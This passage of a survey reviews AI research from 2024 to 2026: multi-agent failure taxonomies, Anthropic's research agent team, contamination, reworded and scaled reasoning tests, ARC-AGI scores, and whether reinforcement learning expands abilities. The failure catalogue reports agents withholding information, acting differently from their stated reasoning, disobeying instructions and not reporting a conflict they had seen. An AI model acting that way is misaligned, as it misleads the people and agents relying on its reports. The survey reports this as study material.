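An improved version did somewhat better with human referees. In March 2025 Sakana reported that it had submitted three generated papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organizers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and Sakana's staff had chosen which papers to submit.

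### A catalogue of team failures

Until 2025, evidence on why agent teams failed came mostly from developers inspecting their own systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) applied one method to several systems. The first version, in March, covered five open-source frameworks and 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The April revision covered seven frameworks, including Magentic-One, and more than 200 tasks. Human experts read the full logs of what each agent wrote and did, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups.

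| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes, with the share of each |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | repeating steps (17.1%), disobeying the task instructions (11.0%), not recognizing when to stop (9.8%), losing the conversation history (3.3%), disobeying the assigned role (0.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | acting differently from the stated reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%), restarting the conversation (2.3%), withholding information (1.7%), ignoring another agent's input (0.2%) |
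| Verification | 21.3% | stopping too early (7.8%), missing or incomplete checks (6.8%), incorrect checks (6.7%) |

In one of the traced failures, a supervisor agent told a phone agent, which operated a simulated phone app, to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read the app's documentation, which specified a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and did not report the conflict. The login failed. The supervisor did not ask what format the app required, and after more failed attempts it marked the task as incomplete. A single agent with the same documentation might have made the same mistake, but correcting it would not have required a message between agents.

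Verification failures often came from checks that tested too little. ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company with roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer, produced a chess program that passed review because the code compiled. No agent had checked whether the program followed the rules of chess.

To find out whether different people would apply the categories in the same way, Cemri and colleagues had annotators label the same traces independently, then discuss their disagreements, sharpen the definitions and repeat. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

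κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance would give 50% agreement, annotators who agree on 94% of decisions have a kappa of (0.94 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.88. Cemri and colleagues' kappa was 0.24 in the first round, 0.92 in the second and 0.84 in the third. Their reported kappa of 0.88 matches the average of the last two rounds.

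That is high agreement, but it rose from 0.24 after the annotators had discussed the definitions, and people who had not taken part might agree less. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which uses a different set of categories, reports a kappa of 0.574 among three annotators on 536 cases. Its measure was also stricter, because annotators counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same combination of categories.

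The human labels cover only part of the data. The version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* published at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025 describes a taxonomy built from 150 traces and a dataset of more than 1,000. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model labelled the dataset's 1,642 traces.

The shares in the table also don't measure how much damage each mode does, because successful runs contain failures too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents with three newer models. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect checks appeared in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Incorrect checks differed more between failed and successful runs than any other mode, although they account for less than 7% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted.

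The shares don't show how much of the trouble came from having a team either, since a single agent can also repeat steps, disobey its instructions or stop too early. Other failures depend on how the team is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the catalogue came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. It argues that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations don't arise in the same way when each agent has its own private context, and that such teams have other failures, such as never discovering that another agent has an ability they need.

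Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. On a small set of programming tasks, it succeeded 25.0% of the time. Clearer instructions for each role raised this to 34.4%, and a new workflow, which sent the code back for revision until the reviewers were satisfied, raised it to 40.6%. The underlying model did not change, so at least some of the failures came from how the team was organized. But most tasks still failed, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that such repairs were not enough.

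### Anthropic's research system

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes the team of agents behind Claude's Research feature, which customers were already using. The feature searches the web and a user's own documents to answer open-ended questions. A lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, typically three to five, which search at the same time. Each subagent has its own context and returns only condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and can create more subagents if something is missing. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

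The main reason for the design is that each subagent has its own context. A subagent can read many pages and pass on a short summary, so the team processes far more text than one context could hold. In one test, Anthropic asked for every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the companies among subagents and found the answer, while a single agent searching for them one after another failed.

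The early versions made mistakes that Cemri and colleagues would have filed under specification. The lead agent created 50 subagents for simple questions. Told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others did the same work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by requiring the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. It also wrote rules for effort into the prompt:

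- A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls.
- A comparison needs two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each.
- Complex research may need more than ten subagents.

The lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another. Human testers also noticed a problem that the automated evaluations had missed. Early versions tended to choose web pages written to rank well in search engines over better sources such as academic papers.

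Anthropic reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation. It did not publish either score. If 90.2% is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, and the scale ends at 100%, the single agent scored at most about 53%. Anthropic chose the questions, built the system and sells it, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. The gain was largest on questions with several independent lines of enquiry, which suit a team best.

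The team also used many more tokens. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. By those averages, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem.

Its evidence came from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of finding obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the figure to 95%. Someone who knew only how many tokens each run used could therefore have predicted most of the differences in performance. This doesn't mean that tokens produced 80% of the 90.2% gain, which Anthropic measured on a different evaluation and did not break down. The result fits the view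 that a team is largely a way to use more computation, but a correlation can't prove it.

Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. It advised against using teams for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, such as most coding. Its comparison does not show how well a single agent would have done with a budget as large as the team's. Other researchers tested this directly in 2025 and 2026.

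## Reasoning models on altered and unfamiliar problems (October 2024 to 2026)

Most of the scores so far come from fixed sets of problems, but users bring different ones. Generalization is success on problems unlike the training examples, and a system can score very highly without it. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell describes a DeepMind program that learned the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. When other researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, the program played much worse. It had learned which move suited each arrangement of pixels, but not the general concept of a paddle.

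For a language model, the new problem can lie at different distances from the familiar ones:

- A reworded problem needs the same steps as a familiar one but has new names, new numbers or an extra sentence.
- A harder problem of the same kind has familiar rules but takes more steps, such as a puzzle with ten disks instead of five.
- A new kind of problem calls for something the model has had little practice in producing, such as a full proof from a model trained on numerical answers.

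Outsiders can only estimate how far a problem is from a model's training data, because most developers keep that data secret. A problem that looks new to a person may closely resemble dozens of problems in the training text.

### Contamination and how to guard against it

Contamination means that a benchmark problem that seems new may have appeared in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark unaided and has memorized the answers to a random tenth of it. Its score will be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%. This can happen without any cheating, because pretraining text comes largely from the web, where people post competition problems, translate them and discuss the solutions. Filters like the one DeepSeek used for R1 remove only some of this text.

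One safeguard is to test models on new problems. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project that evaluates models on newly held mathematics competitions, whose problems did not exist when developers collected their training data. This advantage ends once the problems reach the web, and a new problem may still resemble an old one. Another safeguard is to keep problems unpublished, as ARC Prize does with its private and semi-private puzzles. Researchers can also write a program that generates new versions of a problem, which prevents models from relying on memorized answers but not on familiarity with the type of problem.

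AIME offers a rough comparison of old and new problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out that students did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse. They suggest that the models' training data may have included the 2024 problems. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so small drops are weak evidence. DeepSeek-R1's drop, for example, was about one and a half problems.

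### Reworded problems

In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how rewording affects scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they turned 100 of the questions into templates, replacing names, foods, currencies and numbers with variables. They set conditions that kept the answers sensible, such as requiring a division to come out even. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, and ran 25 models on them.

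Every version of a question needs the same steps, so a model that carried out those steps reliably would score about the same each time. Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Contamination of the training data would produce that pattern, since the original questions were on the web and the new versions were not.

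Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions longer. In one, the task is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call whose per-minute rate drops after the first ten minutes. One added clause lowers the rate again after 25 minutes, and a second gives a discount on bills over $10. A last variant adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows five of the models.

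| | Original 100 questions | Reworded | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B, fine-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

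Rewording alone hardly affected the strongest models. GPT-4o's score stayed the same and o1-mini's rose. o1-preview lost 3.3 points, but a model with a true success rate of 94% will usually score between 89% and 99% on a test of 100 questions. Measured against o1-preview's 94.9% on the full set of 1,319 questions, the drop is about two points.

The size of the rewording effect has been in dispute for smaller models too. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for statistical significance by treating each model's original score as exact and checking whether the 50 new scores differed from it. Ivanova and two co-authors objected that the original score is also a sample, so the test should allow for noise in both the original and new scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that their results would not be significant under those assumptions. Noise can't explain the effect of longer questions,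 though. Two extra clauses more than halved the scores of the two small models but barely lowered o1-preview's.

The irrelevant clause lowered every model's accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 now but would have cost 10% less last year. o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90. Most models did no better when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the distracting clause.

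Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. Textbook word problems rarely include a useless number, so a model can learn to use every number it finds. Schoolchildren may learn the same habit, but the paper gives no human scores for comparison. A few of the questions are also ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and leaving out the donated items is an understandable reading. The kiwi question is not ambiguous, though, and o1-preview failed more than a fifth of the questions in this variant.

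McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1-preview's accuracy on four tasks depended on how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. One task was decoding messages in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so the content of the message should not matter, but o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages correctly when the hidden text was highly probable English and 47% when it was the least probable. The other three tasks included reversing a list of words. o1-preview also used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

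Earlier models had also done far worse on rare versions of a task than on common ones, but o1-preview mostly closed that gap. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. The gap returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues attribute both effects to next-word prediction, which o1's training probably included. The preference for probable text could arise while the model writes its chain of thought, or when it chooses between answers.

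### Planning with more blocks

Researchers at Arizona State University had been testing language models on planning since 2022 with PlanBench, a benchmark built around stacks of blocks. The solver must list the moves that turn a starting arrangement into a goal arrangement, taking one block at a time from the top of a stack. A week after OpenAI released o1-preview, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported the model's results on PlanBench.

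| Problems | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 600 with three to five blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same 600 with misleading names for objects and actions | under 5% | 52.8% |
| The same 600 with random strings as names | about 0% | 37.3% |
| 110 with six to twenty blocks | not reported | 23.6% |
| 100 with an impossible goal, correctly identified | about 0% | 27% |

The renamed problems have the same logic as the originals. Valmeekam and colleagues created the random names for this test, so the names could not have been in any model's training data, and o1-preview's score of 37.3% is strong evidence that it did more than recall familiar text. But a solver that relied only on the rules would have scored equally well on both versions, and o1-preview scored 60 points lower on the renamed problems.

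The drop on larger problems is also bigger than a constant error rate per move can explain. The small problems took between two and 16 moves, and the large ones between 20 and 40. Even if every small problem had taken only two moves, the error rate that left 97.8% of them correct would still leave 64% of 40-move plans correct. So o1-preview must have made more errors per move on the larger problems. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that its use of reasoning tokens levelled off as the plans grew longer, and thought that OpenAI might have capped it, in which case the full o1 could do better.

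o1-preview gave complete plans for 54% of the impossible problems, all of them necessarily wrong. When the names were random, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, and its plans are guaranteed to be correct. o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o.

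Valmeekam and colleagues recommend pairing the model with a verifier, a program that checks every move in a proposed plan. The model tries again until a plan passes. Their follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), reports that this also improved o1's results. Albayaydh and colleagues describe similar results on TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints. GPT-4 satisfied all the constraints 0.6% of the time, stronger reasoning models about 10%, and the best combination of a reasoning model with outside verifiers about 65%.

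### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, published a more systematic test of harder problems. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, and a simulator checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue pieces swap sides along a row in (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The fourth puzzle, Blocks World, resembles PlanBench.

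The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, giving each model 25 attempts per puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model scored close to zero beyond a certain size, which was around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

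Newspapers took the paper as a warning that reasoning models collapse on complex problems, and replies appeared within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Lawsen credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus, raised two main objections. The first, which is correct, was that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving impossible cases, since a boat for three people cannot carry six or more pairs across without breaking the rules. The second was that some full solutions were too long for the token budget. At about 10 tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens has room for the full solution with 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not with 13 (about 82,000).

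Length cannot explain the failures at eight disks, because that solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and argued that the models had chosen to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. The trial was small, and Tower of Hanoi programs are so common that the models may have done little more than recall one.

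Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper. They dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, and added evidence that the token limit did not cause the failures. With eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. They also ran R1 at temperature zero to remove the randomness of sampling, and it failed at the same sizes or smaller ones. Models also failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

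If a model makes its first mistake early, the token limit can't explain the failure, but an accumulation of small errors still can. To finish 255 moves half of the time, a model has to get 99.7% of its moves right. At that accuracy, it would solve 71% of seven-disk towers, 50% of eight-disk ones and 6% of ten-disk ones. A graph of those scores would look like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stayed the same. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses this compounding to explain why fast-growing solutions limit what such models can learn. It also identifies two other limiting factors, the number of possible moves and how local their effects are.

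However, a constant slip rate does not fit all of the data. At one slip every 40 moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved only 46% of five-disk towers, but it solved nearly all of them. Its accuracy per move therefore fell as the tower grew, as o1-preview's did on larger block problems.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, separated some of these explanations. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so the length of the answer no longer mattered. It still broke down at about eight disks. When two instances took turns, they struggled with only four disks, another case of a team doing worse than one instance. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

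When tested only on solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, using as many as 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger boat probably lets the model repeat a simple routine, while the smaller one requires it to search for one of the few safe sequences. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles.

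After the corrections, Shojaee and colleagues have good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand. Their broader claim of a fundamental barrier has much weaker support, since it rests on a few puzzles. They did not let the models run code because they wanted to measure reasoning without tools. A user who only needs the moves can let the model write and run a program.

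### From answers to proofs

AIME problems require only a numerical answer, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers trains a model to produce one. DeepSeek, for example, left proofs out of R1's training. Writing a proof is therefore a new kind of problem for such a model, even when the mathematics is familiar.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models had to write complete solutions, which human experts marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points and each of the other models less than 5%. Leading models were by then doing very well on AIME, a qualifying round for the Olympiad. One reason for the difference may be that an AIME solver can get full marks by noticing a pattern in small cases and assuming that it continues, whereas a proof must justify that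 assumption.

In the main set of model-written proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), graders accepted 87.5% of those for the preliminary round of the British olympiad, 35.1% for the US olympiad and 18.0% for problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In another group of proofs from the corpus, they accepted 66.7% for the US olympiad, so the rates depend heavily on which problems and models the researchers include.

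Four months after the US olympiad, systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once, had officially reached that standard. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model, graded by former medallists. The problems were new, so neither company could have trained on them. But Google DeepMind disclosed that it had trained its system on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of high-quality solutions and some general tips on IMO problems. The models in *Proof or Bluff?* mostly lacked this kind of preparation for writing proofs.

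MathArena's later report, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), includes a proof test on the six problems of the 2026 US olympiad, which a human expert and a jury of language models graded together. Expert marking is slow, and a jury of models makes it easier to test many systems, but it brings back the risk that graders reward proofs that only look right.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI was designed to test new kinds of problem, so every puzzle has its own rule. When o3-preview scored 87.5% on the first version, Chollet was already preparing a harder one with the same format. ARC Prize published his forecast that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computation, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. It was a different model from the one Chollet had in mind and used far less computation, so its score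 is only a loose test of his forecast.

| Test | Date | Model | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness with OpenAI's features | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

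ARC-AGI-2 went from almost unsolved to almost solved in 14 months. In its report on the 2025 competition, ARC Prize described a sign that models had been trained on its puzzles. In its reasoning, a Gemini model used the right colour names for the digits in a grid, although the prompt did not include them. It must have learned them from ARC material in its training data. Such material is easy to find because most of the puzzles are public. This does not mean that the model had memorized the hidden test puzzles.

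ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid pairs with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, the top score had passed 60%.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same day but from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the test. A harness shows the model the state of the game, passes back its chosen action, and determines how much of the earlier play stays in the model's context. A model that loses track of what earlier actions revealed has to discover it again, so good record-keeping helps a lot in a long game. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. ARC Prize's other harness let Astra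 use context-management features that OpenAI had designed, which raised the score by 37 points to 99.9%. Comparisons between companies, or with the 0.5% of March, should therefore use the lower score. The higher score is closer to what a customer who uses OpenAI's own tools could expect. OpenAI declared the benchmark saturated, and ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

Epoch AI added a Tier 4 of especially hard problems to its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of the 50. In June 2026 it issued a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, less than two years after Tao predicted that the hardest of the original problems would remain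 beyond AI for several years. Errors in the old set may have lowered early scores a little, but they cannot explain a rise of this size.

### Transfer or targeted practice

Scores on each new test started very low, and most then rose quickly. One explanation is that training on problems with checkable answers teaches models habits that transfer to new problems, such as splitting up a task, testing a guess and backing out of a dead end, and that scores rise as models get better at using them. The other is that these habits transfer only to similar problems, and that scores rise once developers train their models on material that resembles the new test.

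The low first scores are weak evidence against transfer, because designers of benchmarks like ARC-AGI look for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for current models. If they select puzzles that the models fail, the first scores will be close to zero however general the models' abilities are. The rapid rises are equally weak evidence for transfer, because developers can practise for a benchmark once it is published. Hiding the test puzzles doesn't prevent this, since developers can learn the format and the kinds of rule from the public examples.

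The better evidence comes from problems that nobody chose for being hard for models and that no developer could have prepared for. The randomly renamed block problems come close to this. o1-preview solved 37% of them and earlier models almost none, so some ability transferred, though much of it was lost when the names changed. The 2025 US olympiad also comes close, because it was written for students. Models that were excellent at AIME mostly failed at the olympiad's proofs, and the system that succeeded at the IMO in July had trained on proofs. This makes targeted practice the more likely explanation for the step from answers to proofs. It is weaker evidence about ARC-AGI-3, where practice on similar games and better general exploration would both raise the score.

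Mitchell has proposed a benchmark that measures the distances directly, with variations on each task, other tasks that use the same concept, and tasks that apply the concept in an unrelated domain. It would limit computation and have a private set of many more than 100 puzzles. A model that had only practised the format would do well on the variations and worse on the other tasks. Developers could also help by disclosing what they trained on and letting outsiders test a version without that training.

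## Whether training on its own answers gives a model new abilities (2025 to 2026)

Besides targeted practice, reasoning models train on their own solutions, and in 2025 researchers began to measure what that training adds. It may make a model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, which researchers call sharpening, or it may enable the model to solve problems it previously failed no matter how many times it tried, which they call expansion.

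Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts. The chance that 32 attempts include at least one success (pass@32) is 1 − 0.9³², or 97%. Training that raises the success rate to 60% is sharpening, because a single attempt becomes six times as likely to succeed while pass@32 only rises from 97% to almost 100%. If the success rate had started at 0.01%, pass@32 would have been 0.3%, and raising the rate to 60% would in practice have been expansion. The boundary depends on the number of attempts, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so enough sampling would eventually produce almost any solution.

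Sharpening is very useful to a user who gets one answer and can't check it. It is less encouraging for anyone hoping a model can keep improving without outside help, because gains from consistency alone eventually run out.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the training used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. The researchers sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did far better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter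 base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for coding problems and for mathematics problems with images.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and 500 from MATH.

| Training steps | Olympiad problems, 1 attempt | Olympiad problems, 256 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
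|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained model reached slightly more of the MATH problems than the base model did, and the other five training algorithms tested also outperformed the base model on MATH, so base models do not always lead at large k. The decline with further training is clearer. By step 450, the model reached about 43 fewer of the 821 olympiad problems than the base model. Over the last 300 steps, its single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on the test problems, which suggests that it was overfitting to a small training set. That may explain part of the lost coverage.

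Results on individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

With this many attempts, lucky answers become a serious problem, especially on AIME, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind the rarest successes. On the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, five of the six clear cases included at least one sound solution. They also printed two examples of correct reasoning by the base model, but one is less sound than they suggest. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model twice reached a contradiction, started again, and arrived at the right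 answer, 73. Along the way, it added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancelled out. The method was right, but the example shows how hard it is to decide what counts as solving a problem. Luck is much less of a concern in the programming results.

Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions. The base model gave those solutions about the same probability as its own most typical ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, though they checked only two problems. They think this happens because reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that turn up among the samples. With eight samples per question, a kind of solution that the base model produces once in a thousand attempts will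 appear in fewer than 1% of groups, so training can rarely reinforce it.

With distillation, by contrast, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. DeepSeek-R1 had supplied solutions that the Qwen model would hardly ever have produced itself.

### Longer training and a case for expansion

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base. Their controlled run lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training would do this, claiming that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that presents problems in a planned order.

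The two sides can both be right, because problems consist of steps. Suppose a problem needs two unusual steps, each of which the model takes in 0.5% of its attempts. If the steps are independent, the model solves the problem once in 40,000 attempts, and a set of 128 samples includes a solution only 0.3% of the time. Other training problems may need just one of those steps, so the model sometimes solves them and training reinforces the step. Once each step has a 50% chance, the model solves the original problem a quarter of the time. Training has expanded the set of problems the model can solve, even though it only sharpened steps the model could already take. This requires a wide range of training problems and enough time for each step to become common, so short runs on a few thousand questions are a poor test of it.

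Evidence from a small model is consistent with this view but doesn't settle the dispute. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered wrongly with greedy decoding before training and correctly afterwards. The untrained model solved them on 23.5% of random attempts, and it solved all 29 at least once within 64 attempts. In short runs, most of the improvement came from formatting the answer properly, while sustained training added a modest gain in reasoning. Grade-school problems leave little room for a model to gain new abilities, so the result is better evidence of what drives quick gains than of the limits of long training.

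### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be very informative. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, so wrong solutions were as likely to be rewarded as right ones. The model's score on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on the true answers. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong answer added 24.1 points, and rewarding answers in the expected format added 13.8.

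*Spurious Rewards* offers one explanation, attributing the gain to clipping in GRPO's update formula. With random rewards, a response is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one, so without clipping the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel out. With a limit of 20%, clipping removes upward pushes on a token whose probability has already risen by more than a fifth, and downward pushes on one whose probability has fallen by more than a fifth. A token that starts at 90% can't rise by a fifth, because that would take it past 100%, but it can easily fall by a fifth. The remaining pushes are therefore upward on average, and habits that were already strong become stronger.

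One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in computer code, although nothing runs the code. Its solutions that use code are correct more often than those that don't. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post in Interconnects, the newsletter of paper co-author Nathan Lambert, reports that about 65% of responses used code before training and over 90% did after training with spurious rewards.

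Other researchers have challenged this explanation. One alternative is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in its training data. Given the first 60% of each of the 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute. Training with random rewards could then make memorized solutions easier to bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama or lowered its score. According to the same paper, a mismatch between the training and test prompts probably made the model's starting score too low. Shao and colleagues' follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports that concern, since changing the prompt without any training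 improved the model's result on the same test by 19.4%.

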